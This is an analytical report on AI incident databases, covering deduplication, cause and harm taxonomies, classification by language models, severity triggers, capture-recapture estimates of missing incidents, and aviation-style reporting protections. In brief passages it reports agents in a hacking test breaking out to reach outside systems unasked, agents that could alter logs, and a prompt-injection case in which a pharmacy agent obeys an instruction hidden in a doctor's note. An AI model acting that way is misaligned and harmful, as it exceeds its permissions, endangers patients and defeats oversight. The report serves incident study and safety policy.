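Official data can contain duplicates too. The US road safety regulator may hold several reports of the same self-driving car crash, because more than one company reported it or one company sent an update. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that the authority give the first report a number and that the company quote it in every later one. Official reports could then be matched without guesswork, but news articles would still lack the number because journalists won't know it.

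### One fault and many events

Suppose an editor knows that the same scanning fault caused both overdoses. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure like this is one incident or many. A single record would leave the second patient out of the count, but creating a record for every event could overwhelm the database if a fault affected 10,000 prescriptions.

Computer security has a partial answer in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, a catalogue that McGregor holds up as an example to governments. It gives each software flaw a permanent public number. CVE-2021-44228, for instance, is a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software, and its number stays the same however many break-ins it leads to. A vendor, a researcher and a government agency can all use the number and be sure they mean the same flaw.

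The AIID has adopted part of this approach. Like CVE, it uses permanent numbers and distinguishes a weakness from an event that results from it. By 2022, its review queue held a backlog of reports that described a danger but no harmful event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) drew on aviation and computer security databases to propose indexing such "issues" alongside incidents, with variants for repeated failures.

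An AIID incident number identifies an event, while a CVE number identifies a flaw. If the editor files the second overdose as a variant of the first, the first patient's record also has to serve as the record of the scanning fault. It would be clearer to number the fault and each overdose separately and link them. A regulator could then count patients, and an engineer could count faults.

This would work well for the scanning software, because its fault is in a specific piece of code that the supplier can repair and test. It would be harder if the model itself tended to misread doses. Reading "5 mg, previously 10 mg" as 10 mg might or might not be the same fault as reading "1.0 mg" as 10 mg, and retraining could make both errors rarer without eliminating either. Numbers for model faults would also need confidence marks.

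The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks to add together related computer incidents that share a root cause. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) adapt this rule for AI, proposing that incidents be assessed together if they share a technical, capability-related or contextual cause and occur within a set period. One of their cases is the Grok chatbot's image generator, which at its peak produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people an hour. A single image might rate as moderate harm, so an assessor who judged the images one by one would never record anything more severe.

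### Cause and harm

Once a record exists, editors or software sort it into categories. Some taxonomies classify incidents by cause and others by harm. The AIID hosts several taxonomies, on the view that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, but none covers the whole database.

Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) is a taxonomy of causes that covers the AI system's purpose, its technology and the technical reason it failed. Each label is marked "known" or "potential". MIT's causal taxonomy is simpler and covers whether a human or an AI system caused the event, whether the event was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment.

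CSET's taxonomy classifies harm by whether it is tangible, such as injury or financial loss, or intangible, and by whether it has occurred or may yet occur. MIT also has a taxonomy of seven domains divided into 24 subdomains, which Sidhu and colleagues group with the taxonomies of harm.

The table applies all four to the pharmacy overdose, first as an ordinary misreading and then as an attack in which someone hid an instruction in the doctor's note.

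| Taxonomy | Agent misread the note | Attacker hid an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Goal: processing prescriptions. Method: language model. Failure: misread input (potential) | Same goal and method. Failure: obeyed text in the input (potential) |
| MIT causal | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Human, intentional, after deployment |
| CSET | Tangible harm to physical health, has occurred | The same |
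| MIT domains | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Malicious actors |

The patient's injury is identical in both columns, so CSET's labels stay the same. MIT's domain changes, which suggests that MIT's taxonomy doesn't classify harm. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the taxonomy as covering types of risk and points out that it has no category for physical harm, so readers can't use the domains to count how many people AI systems have injured.

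Harm labels are usually available sooner than cause labels, since a hospital can diagnose bleeding long before anyone has examined the logs. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria for escalating an incident partly because people can rarely determine it during triage. Cause labels are still worth waiting for because they indicate what to repair. CSET eventually needed both kinds of label. It applied its harm framework to more than 200 AIID incidents and then, in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, identified six mechanisms behind them, some intentional and some not.

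Categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues note that under a taxonomy of methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, most incidents would now be classified as "other". Revising the categories solves this, but new records then cannot be compared with older ones unless someone reclassifies those too. Some categories also hardly divide the data. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which applies MIT's taxonomies and others to the AIID's records, classifies only 2% of incidents as occurring before deployment. Intent is more informative, since about half of the incidents are labelled intentional.

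### Deciding what to count

Mengesha and colleagues address the counting problem by having the analyst define the unit of counting, without changing the database. Their SORT framework has four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. Together these form the question "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?"

For the pharmacy, an analyst might ask how many repeat prescriptions (S) that the agent approved without a pharmacist's check (O) had the wrong dose (R) per month (T). If one patient received three wrong prescriptions in March, the answer for that month is three. If the subject were patients instead of prescriptions, the answer would be one. Both are correct, and a reader can tell from the question which one the analyst means.

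The opportunity part adds a measure of how much people use the system, which incident databases lack. An incident count can rise because a system has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because journalists have taken an interest. US regulators recorded 537 crashes of self-driving vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

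They call this pattern "mitigating" because use is growing while harm per use falls. If both grow, the harm is "escalating"; if use shrinks but harm per use grows, it is "concentrating"; if both shrink, it is "receding". The label does not show whether total harm rose or fell, so "mitigating" can sound reassuring even though crashes nearly doubled that year.

The method's results depend on the quality of its estimates. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots responded badly to people at risk of self-harm in 2.4 million US conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Conversations about self-harm rose faster, from 4 million to 12 million, so this also counts as mitigating, but with a probability of only 59%. The improvement comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own figures for how often its models respond well, which Mengesha and colleagues apply to every other chatbot. Companion apps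 popular with teenagers may respond quite differently.

The AIID could not have settled the matter. A language model found two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. It estimated that those 12 records covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, because two of them describe problems across whole platforms. The program's rule is to abstain when either year has fewer than three matches, as 2024 does.

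SORT also works badly for deliberate attacks, because attackers don't report how often they try. Mengesha and colleagues found that deepfake scams and AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms were unclassifiable. This finding is still useful because it shows which data someone would need to start collecting.

### How well language models classify

The AIID's April 2025 trial of automated classification and the MIT tracker are two stages of the same project, so they are not independent evidence. Mylius built the tool, which called a version of Claude Sonnet twice for each incident. The first call summarised the source reports, listed the harms and assigned the risk categories. The second rated the severity of each harm using only that list, because commentary in the original articles had led to wrong ratings. The tool also stored a short reason for every label and a confidence rating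 for each incident.

Spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and a few were much further off. Errors were more common for harms that are hard to quantify. Mylius could usually see what had gone wrong from the stored reasons.

In June 2026 MIT published a pilot study that compared eight models with people. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 AIID incidents under five taxonomies, using the same instructions as the models. They then settled their differences, and the researchers scored each model against the agreed labels.

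The reviewers often disagreed at first. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, their agreement was 0.31 on severity of harm and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU's AI Act. Several models did at least as well as this human baseline on severity, cause and domain. On the EU risk level, four of the eight models did worse than chance. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 study the models' reasoning and propose clearer instructions, after which Opus 4.6 reached the human baseline on all five taxonomies. It also gave the same answer 94% of the time when classifying the same incident repeatedly, compared with 69% for the least consistent model.

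A test on ten incidents can show little more than that a method is worth testing further. If a model gets the right domain for eight of the ten, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 44% and 97%. The 100 severity ratings cover the same ten incidents, with ten ratings for each. The researchers also tested the instructions on the same incidents they had used to improve them, so the results may overstate how well the method works on new incidents. MIT plans a larger study with some incidents held back for testing.

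Another weakness of the comparison with people is that the reviewers' score measures how well the two agreed with each other, while the models' scores measure agreement with the consensus the reviewers reached through discussion. Discussion removes some individual mistakes, so a model could beat the human score without being better than either reviewer. A fairer test would measure how well a third person, who took no part in the discussion, agrees with the same consensus.

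Mengesha and colleagues made a more even comparison by testing the model in their program for searching incident databases against individual people. The model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another on whether an incident matched the question. For self-driving cars, though, it did clearly worse at judging whether the harmful event itself had occurred, with an agreement score of 0.51 compared with 0.80 between people. Each topic had only three or four people, so this too is a rough check.

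Newer models will probably do better than those in either test, but the severity scale may be a bigger problem than the model. If two careful people reading the same articles have an agreement score of 0.31, no classifier can match both of them on the cases where they disagree.

### Severity and the level that triggers an alert

The OECD's criteria have five severity levels: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. This scale combines whether harm occurred with how bad it was or could be, so a near-miss at a nuclear plant would rank below a minor injury. The MIT tracker rates severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for each of ten types of harm. Mylius does not claim that a given level is equally bad across types, so a 4 for financial loss may be less serious than a 4 for physical harm.

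That caution is lost once someone uses level 4 as a trigger, as Gomez and colleagues did in their eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. In general, an incident qualifies if it reaches level 4 in any type of harm and spreads across borders. A few events qualify before any harm is confirmed, including theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control over a model. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

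Under the criteria, five of the ten incidents tested warranted an international response, two warranted an alert to share information, and three warranted no action. The pharmacy overdose would probably warrant no action on its own, but would warrant an alert if pharmacies abroad used the same agent.

The trial exposed a gap in the severity scale, which has no way to combine scores across types of harm. The Grok images and a pattern of psychological harm among chatbot users each scored 3 in several types but did not reach level 4 in any, although regulators treated such harm as severe. Gomez and colleagues still list both among the five cases that called for a response, because the harm was severe in aggregate. This is sensible, but it rests on the assessors' judgement rather than the scores.

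A fixed trigger also makes small disagreements between raters matter more. If one reviewer gives an incident a 3 and another a 4, that one point decides whether anyone receives a warning. Given how often MIT's reviewers disagreed, a platform should have a second person rate any incident scored within a point of the trigger.

For some harms, the number of people affected is the wrong trigger for an incident report because it is always high. OpenAI, for example, has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and escalate only when losses exceed a set tolerance. A chatbot company would similarly report an unusual rise in the share of users at risk. Companies would need to define the signs in the same way and measure them continuously,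 but so far they have published only occasional figures, based on different definitions.

Choosing these levels is partly a value judgment. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that deaths and financial losses fit a numerical threshold more easily than humiliation or a gradual loss of trust, so easily measured harms tend to get more attention. They offer their criteria for legitimate decision-makers to debate. At present, legislators set the levels for legally required reports, the makers of each database set their own scales, and developers decide what counts as abnormal in their own data.

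Developers have the best data and the most to lose from a low threshold, so they shouldn't have the final say. DORA is a workable model for a public authority. A bank's incident counts towards the threshold if, for example, it affects more than 100,000 clients or lasts more than 24 hours. A bank can check these criteria within a day, and they are far lower than California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An authority could set a similar minimum for AI. If the platform published each severity rating and the reason for it, anyone who wanted earlier warnings could choose a lower level.

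## What share of incidents the databases capture

A severity threshold works only on recorded incidents, and nobody knows what share of AI incidents the public databases record. The share is probably small, and it varies greatly with the kind of event. The databases are very likely to record a fatal robotaxi crash in an American city. They may miss a pharmacy agent that doubles one patient's dose, and they will almost certainly miss a credit-scoring model that penalises certain neighbourhoods for years.

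### Why the counts are rising

Both the AIID and AIM show a sharp increase in recorded incidents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI by a Stanford University institute, counts 362 AIID incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. The yearly figure stayed under 100 until 2022. AIM's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes gained share of coverage, some lost it, and others rose and fell. Because total coverage is growing, a theme can lose share even as the number of reported incidents in it increases. For example, if a theme's share halved while the total tripled, its reported incidents would rise by 50%.

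The AIID's records give a clearer idea of which kinds of incidents grew. Using MIT's automated labels, Booth (2026) found in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that malicious use, especially for scams and disinformation, had risen the most, growing eightfold since 2022. Harm from interacting with chatbots, such as delusions, also rose. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. Since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those linked to self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

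Counts like these can rise for four reasons. AI systems may do more harm per use, people may use them more, journalists may cover a larger share of the harm, or the database may pick up a larger share of the coverage. These factors multiply, so modest changes have a large combined effect. The AIID's yearly count rose by more than half between 2024 and 2025, which would have happened if each factor had grown by only 12%.

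Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of weekly chatbot users in the US rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. This sevenfold increase is far larger than the 55% rise in the AIID's yearly count, though many AIID incidents don't involve chatbots.

Press attention has grown too, and Atherton told Booth that the rise in AIID incidents partly reflects it. In a conference talk in January, the OECD (2026) reported that incidents have remained a stable share of all the AI-related events it detects, so news of AI incidents has grown about as fast as AI news in general. This counts against the idea that journalists have simply become more interested in bad news about AI. But it doesn't show how much of the growth comes from wider use of AI and how much from greater press attention, because both would increase AI news of every kind.

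The AIID shows most clearly how searching affects incident counts. RockCyber, a cybersecurity firm, cites an analysis that attributes a dip in the number of incidents added in 2022 to limits on collection rather than to fewer incidents. If that is right, growth measured from 2022 starts from too low a base. Editors also keep adding older events, which changes the totals for past years. Stanford HAI therefore warns that its figures may not match the database's current ones. AIM has no editors searching for stories, but its change of software in November 2024 may have shifted its monthly count.

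To find out whether harm itself is growing, researchers need a source that doesn't depend on the press. One such source is a survey of business leaders that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations said they had experienced AI incidents. The average number of incidents among those organisations hardly changed, from about 4.3 to 4.4, taking the middle of each range in the survey and 12 for "ten or more". Stanford HAI presents the rise in the share with three to five incidents, from 30% to 50%, as an increase in incidents, but the share with ten or more fell from 11% to 8%.

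The survey leaves out China, and companies may overlook incidents or choose not to disclose them. It would also miss most deepfake scams, because the victims are usually individuals. Still, its results don't show AI incidents inside organisations growing nearly as fast as the public incident counts.

### Gaps that researchers have found

Databases miss some incidents because of the language in which they were reported. The largest category in the AIID's batch for February to April 2026 is 22 scams that used synthetic media, such as fake videos of doctors selling creams. At least nine of the 22 came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, because Atherton, an editor, had been searching Balkan news for missed events. At least seven of those nine dated from 2023 or 2024. One editor's search of one region therefore supplied about 40% of the category. The number of similar scams reported in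 regions that nobody has searched is unknown.

By spring 2026 the AIID had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named people. Mengesha and colleagues learned from correspondence with the database that most contributors submit articles they happen to read rather than searching for incidents. An incident therefore usually enters the database only if a journalist writes about it and one of a small group of readers comes across the article.

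Other incidents are in a database but hard to find. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked for harm to workers in AIM and the AIID. AIM's filter for affected groups returned 600 US incidents involving workers between January 2023 and August 2024. The AIID had no such filter, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents and searched the source reports for seven terms, including "hiring", "scheduling" and "worker death". The search returned 126 incidents, and Ledford kept the 57 in which AI had already contributed to harm or risk for people at work.

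These figures do not show that AIM captures ten times as many labour incidents, because the two sets were selected differently. AIM had marked 35% of its 600 as future threats, whereas Ledford excluded speculation from the AIID set. Ledford also left out most deepfakes and any errors in paying social benefits. The AIID set covered all years, while the AIM set covered only 19 months. The study is better evidence of how poorly the databases serve someone with a specific question. A search of the AIID for "compensation" returned 33 incidents, of which only 11 were about harm to workers. Ledford's set may also be incomplete, because a keyword search misses articles that use other words.

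Existing incident records usually lack the company's account. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents that the AIID held in March 2025, along with their 4,743 source reports. Editors had tagged an official response from a developer, deployer or other responsible party in only 48 incidents, or 5%. The tagging began in 2023, so editors may have overlooked responses to older cases, but the share for new incidents since then was only 5.8%.

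*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) reports at least one response to the incident in about 71% of 9,705 entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. A language model identified the responses from one article per entry. They include lawsuits, arrests and fines as well as actions by the company responsible. Courts and regulators leave public records, but companies usually don't announce that they have retrained a model or improved its monitoring, so the databases record legal consequences better than repairs. The paper's percentages also give extra weight to well-known cases, because incidents in more than one database are counted more than once.

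*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found that the companies involved publicly reported fewer than 2% of incidents themselves. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must also describe the risks that matter to investors, so the paper tested whether these filings could fill the gap. It compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies had disclosed before and after each one. In half of the cases, the company had never mentioned that type of risk. The filings covered the risk type in 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information or democratic processes. The press also tends to miss such diffuse harms.

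### Estimating the number of missing incidents

Epidemiologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many cases no list includes. The name comes from biologists, who estimate the size of a wild animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then checking how many of the next catch are marked.

The method needs two lists of incidents. The share of the second list that also appears on the first estimates the first list's share of all incidents. The estimated total number of incidents is N = n1 × n2 / m, where n1 and n2 are the sizes of the lists and m is the number of incidents on both.

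Suppose one database has 300 incidents from a certain year, another has 400, and 120 are in both. The first database has 120 of the second's 400 incidents, or 30%. Its 300 incidents should therefore be about 30% of all incidents that year, which puts the total at about 1,000. Together the databases hold 580 different incidents (300 + 400 − 120), so about 420 are in neither.

The formula works only if an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Two databases that both depend on the press don't meet this condition. Suppose 1,000 incidents happened but journalists covered only 500. Lists of 300 and 400, drawn at random from those 500, would share about 240. The formula would then give a total of 500, the number the press covered, instead of 1,000. Together the lists would hold 460 incidents, so they would seem 92% complete when they were really 46% complete.

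Differences in press coverage lower the estimate further. Both databases will almost certainly include a famous case reported by hundreds of outlets, but both may miss one that appeared only in a local paper.

Poor matching, by contrast, raises the estimate. If a program recognised only half of the 120 shared incidents, m would be 60 and the estimate would double to 2,000. Duplicates also raise the estimate, because they inflate the size of a list. Both problems are likely with AIM, whose records often split one event into several. The AIID's editors could also raise the estimate by searching for events that other databases lacked. The estimate is therefore a safe minimum only if the lists have been carefully cleaned and matched.

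Nobody seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents, or even a count of the overlap between databases. Mengesha and colleagues say only that the AIID and AIM probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. Allmendinger and colleagues came closest by merging AIID, AIAAIC and AIM records from 2016 to early September 2026 into 9,001 incidents, of which 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 from AIM alone. These totals don't show how many of the 2,872 were also in AIM, and the estimate depends heavily on that number. The table applies the formula to three guesses at that overlap.

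| Incidents shared with AIM (assumed) | Estimated total | Share that the three databases hold |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | About 38,000 | 24% |
| 1,000 | About 20,500 | 44% |
| 2,000 | About 11,700 | 77% |

Allmendinger and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers may be able to replace the guesses with a real figure. Calculating it would be worthwhile, but the figure would mostly describe incidents that reach the press.

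A list of incidents that doesn't depend on news would be more useful. One already exists for self-driving cars, because companies must report crashes to the US road safety regulator. A researcher could measure what share of the serious crashes on that list also appear in the AIID, without needing the formula. That share would probably be higher than for other AI incidents, since journalists follow self-driving cars closely.

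Similar lists for other harms could come from courts, insurers or hospitals. The OECD plans to expand AIM to include court rulings, decisions by supervisory authorities and direct submissions. If it labels each record with its source, researchers can compare the incidents found in the news with those from other sources.

### Events that rarely reach the news

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an incident and a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, and keep a record. The record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. Even if 70% of the incidents that reached each filter passed it, only about 12% would pass all six.

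In the pharmacy case, the databases could have missed the overdose in several ways. The doctors could have put the bleeding down to the patient's age, or the family could have blamed the pharmacist and never heard about the agent. The chain could have settled the complaint privately before the local paper learned of it.

Incidents during internal testing often go unnoticed, because there may be no outside victim. Anthropic found four break-ins in its test logs, one of which it had missed from January to August. Even when a developer finds an incident, outsiders can't analyse it or hold anyone to account if the report stays in an internal database, as Ezell and colleagues point out.

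Business use probably produces many more incidents than the databases contain. At the 2025 rates, 800 out of 10,000 organisations like those in the McKinsey survey would have had AI incidents, about 3,500 in total. That is nearly ten times the AIID's worldwide count for the year, and far more than 10,000 organisations use AI. Companies may have counted minor problems that an AIID editor would reject, but this would explain the gap only if most of the incidents they counted were trivial. Companies also have strong reasons to keep incidents private, including the risk of lawsuits.

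Harm spread across many people may never become a news event. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

Harmful private conversations also rarely appear in the databases. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that there were 4 million harmful US conversations that year, while the AIID had 12 matching records, only six of which described individual people. Most of those conversations may not have led to physical harm, so six in 4 million is not the AIID's capture rate. But a news database can never measure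 how often chatbots give harmful answers, which requires data from the companies or surveys of users.

Failures of classified systems may leave no public trace. A military or intelligence agency can know what went wrong, but its staff can be legally barred from discussing it. Mengesha and colleagues also mention terrorism-related incidents that governments keep quiet for national security reasons.

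### What the data can be used for

The databases are good for finding examples. An engineer building a pharmacy agent can look up how other agents have misread their inputs, and a legislator can show that a certain kind of harm has happened. One well-documented case is enough for either purpose, no matter how many others are missing.

The databases can also set a lower bound, since six well-supported cases of a harm mean that at least six occurred. An analyst has to remove duplicates and general articles first. Doing so reduced AIM's 77 matching records on chatbots and self-harm in 2025 to three cases. Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably undercounts most forms of harm. That is plausible for broad categories, but in a narrow one a single famous case can produce dozens of records, which could push the count above the true number.

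Researchers can also compare how people react to similar incidents. Richards and colleagues found that deepfake cases with no known developer or deployer seemed to prompt the most demand for new laws, while many incidents involving large technology companies drew few or no formal responses. Their sample is biased, as they acknowledge, so their comparisons between recorded cases are more reliable than any percentage estimated from it for AI incidents in general.

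Trends are usable only if a database captures about the same share of incidents over time. If it always captures 10%, twice as many records means twice as many incidents. But if the real number doubles while the captured share rises from 10% to 15%, the records triple. The captured share has probably changed a lot since 2022, because the press pays more attention, AIM has new software and the AIID's editors have searched new regions. A steep rise in one category is therefore a good reason to investigate, but doesn't prove that harm is growing.

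Calculating rates of harm from the data requires a separate measure of how much people use the systems. An absence of records does not show that a product is safe, particularly if it is used mainly inside companies or in countries whose press few contributors read.

Incident counts are a poor basis for ranking companies, because many incidents can't be traced to a developer. Booth reports that more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. Suppose that out of 100 incidents, 30 name company A, 20 name company B, and 35 have no known developer. If B's tools were behind 20 of the unknown cases and A's were behind five, B would have the worse record, with 40 incidents to A's 35.

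The missing names also follow a pattern. When a scam spreads on Facebook or Instagram, Atherton explains, reports name Meta but seldom the tool that made the fake video. A ranking would therefore count against the owners of large platforms and favour the makers of tools that are hard to trace. It would also count against companies that disclose their own failures. Anthropic's disclosures in October added to its public record, but a competitor that logged identical incidents and published nothing could have kept a clean record.

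## Protecting those who report

A company that discloses a failure risks much worse than a poor ranking. A candid incident report records what went wrong, who knew and when, which a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer might otherwise spend months trying to establish. Suppose the developer of the pharmacy's agent wrote in its April report that an engineer had noticed cut-off notes in February. Other companies would learn that the fault can be spotted early, but the patient's family would also learn that the developer could have prevented the overdose, and rivals could show the report to the developer's customers.

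Hiring lawyers to run the investigation doesn't reliably keep the results private. In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Legal privilege protects what a company tells its lawyers to get advice, but it doesn't cover the underlying facts. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its law firm commission a report from the security company Mandiant. A federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that lawyers often respond to this risk by telling investigators to leave out recommendations or write no final report, so the company learns less from its own failure.

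AI developers now face this problem with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which relays Curi's unnamed source, each demand is more than 50 pages long. The FTC also wants records of safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and plans to make executives testify. Because the FTC can act against deceptive claims, an internal report that a safeguard often fails could become evidence if the company had marketed the safeguard as reliable.

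The FTC confirmed its investigation several days before Anthropic's disclosure of 9 October, so the disclosure did not start it. There is also no public evidence that any company has withheld a report because of the FTC's demands. But METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, is also under investigation, so even outside groups that examine incidents may now expect questions from the FTC.

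### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low the controller's clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

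The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA began receiving the reports instead. NASA has no power to punish pilots. The FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46 and its regulations describe how the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works:

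1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a report, with their name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the reporter with questions.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it as proof of filing. It removes identifying details from the report, normally within 72 hours if the analysts have no questions.
4. If the report describes a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can correct it, such as the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. NASA can't order anyone to act.
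5. NASA adds a selection of the reports to a public database and discusses some of them in a monthly newsletter.

The reporter gets two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, to take enforcement action. But the FAA may learn about the same mistake from another source, such as a controller who saw the aircraft at the wrong altitude. It can then still formally find that the pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

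- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot filed within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Reports about crimes and accidents get neither protection. NASA passes them to the authorities with the names still attached.

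The system has received around two million reports since 1976, and was receiving roughly 100,000 a year before the pandemic. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The volume of reports shows that people will report their own mistakes if they trust the recipient and gain something by reporting. NASA warns that because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how often those mistakes happen. Pilots have the most to gain from reporting when they may have broken a rule, so the data probably overrepresent violations and underrepresent hazards that were nobody's fault.

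### Public investigation of accidents

Once somebody has died or suffered serious injury, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes over. Airlines must notify it immediately after an accident. The board is independent of the FAA, can compel people to provide evidence, and publishes its factual findings, the probable cause and its recommendations, naming the company.

US federal law bars plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages, although they can use the investigators' factual findings. The board can't publish cockpit voice recordings, but it does release transcripts of the relevant parts. Someone investigating an AI incident could do the same with users' conversations, quoting the lines that explain a failure and withholding the rest.

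| | ASRS | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Mistakes, hazards and near-misses | Accidents and some serious incidents |
| Starts with | A voluntary report | A compulsory notice |
| Names | Removed | Operator and manufacturer published |
| Protection | No use of the report in enforcement; usually no penalty | Report barred as evidence in damages suits |
| Output | Alerts, a newsletter and a database | Findings of cause and recommendations |

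The two agencies complement each other. A pilot who nearly hits a mountain can explain why without fear of suspension, and the families of passengers who die in a crash can read a public account of it. A scheme that copied only the ASRS's confidentiality would lack these public accounts.

### How far the aviation model fits AI

Removing a pilot's name from a report hides who filed it because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train the most powerful AI models. Anyone who follows the news would recognize OpenAI in a report that "agents in a hacking test broke into a library of open-source models." Removing more detail would hide the company better, but other developers need to know how the agents reached the internet.

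Deployers are much more numerous than the largest developers. If the pharmacy chain reported that an agent had doubled a dose because a scanner cut off a line, readers would struggle to identify the chain unless the newspaper had already run the story. An ASRS for AI would therefore suit hospitals, banks and shops better than the largest developers. It could also accept reports from individual workers, just as pilots can report to NASA without their airline's permission.

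The other difficulty is that the reporter is a company. A pilot's mistake can be simply inadvertent, but OpenAI deliberately ran a hacking test with safety filters off, and its agents then did something nobody had asked for. Whoever writes a waiver for inadvertent violations would have to decide whether the deliberate test or the unrequested action counts. They would also have to decide when the filing window starts. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip roughly nine days after discovering it, so it would have met a 10-day limit that ran from discovery. If the limit ran from when the company should have known, a regulator could argue that 72 days without checking the test logs was too long.

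The FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program is a closer precedent because it is for companies. The FAA forgoes a fine if the violation was inadvertent and the airline reports it before the agency learns of it, stops it immediately, and then carries out a fix that satisfies the FAA. The FAA knows the company's identity throughout, so the program doesn't depend on anonymity.

Waiving fines for companies that disclose their own violations depends on a regulator that checks whether they fixed the problem. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 jets without mandatory inspections for cracks in the fuselage. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, and Southwest kept flying uninspected jets for several more days. Two FAA inspectors exposed the case, and the airline eventually paid $7.5 million. An AI regulator that waives a fine should therefore check for itself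 that the problem was fixed, particularly if the company's agents can alter the logs.

### Safe harbours

GovAI's proposal to test safe harbours makes sense because nobody knows how often fear of regulators stops companies from reporting. For two years, a state could waive penalties for near-misses that companies report within, say, 10 days of discovery. It could then compare the number and detail of the reports with those from the previous two years.

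The US government has moved towards a safe harbour, but it isn't clear whom it would protect. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) cites an unnamed official who said that the 12 months of leniency the Super Intelligence Force requested at its 12 November meeting might be extended, and that older standards for regulatory action might discourage companies from sharing information. The article describes the aim as getting AI companies to report critical incidents, and calls it a turnaround from the Force's warnings in October.

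Other accounts of the meeting describe legal protection for a different group. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story based on an official statement, reports that the Force discussed how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could describe attacks without fear of legal consequences. National standards for AI developers' own incident reports were a separate item. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a Washington think tank's newsletter, likewise reports that the leniency was for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks and would cover reports made in good faith.

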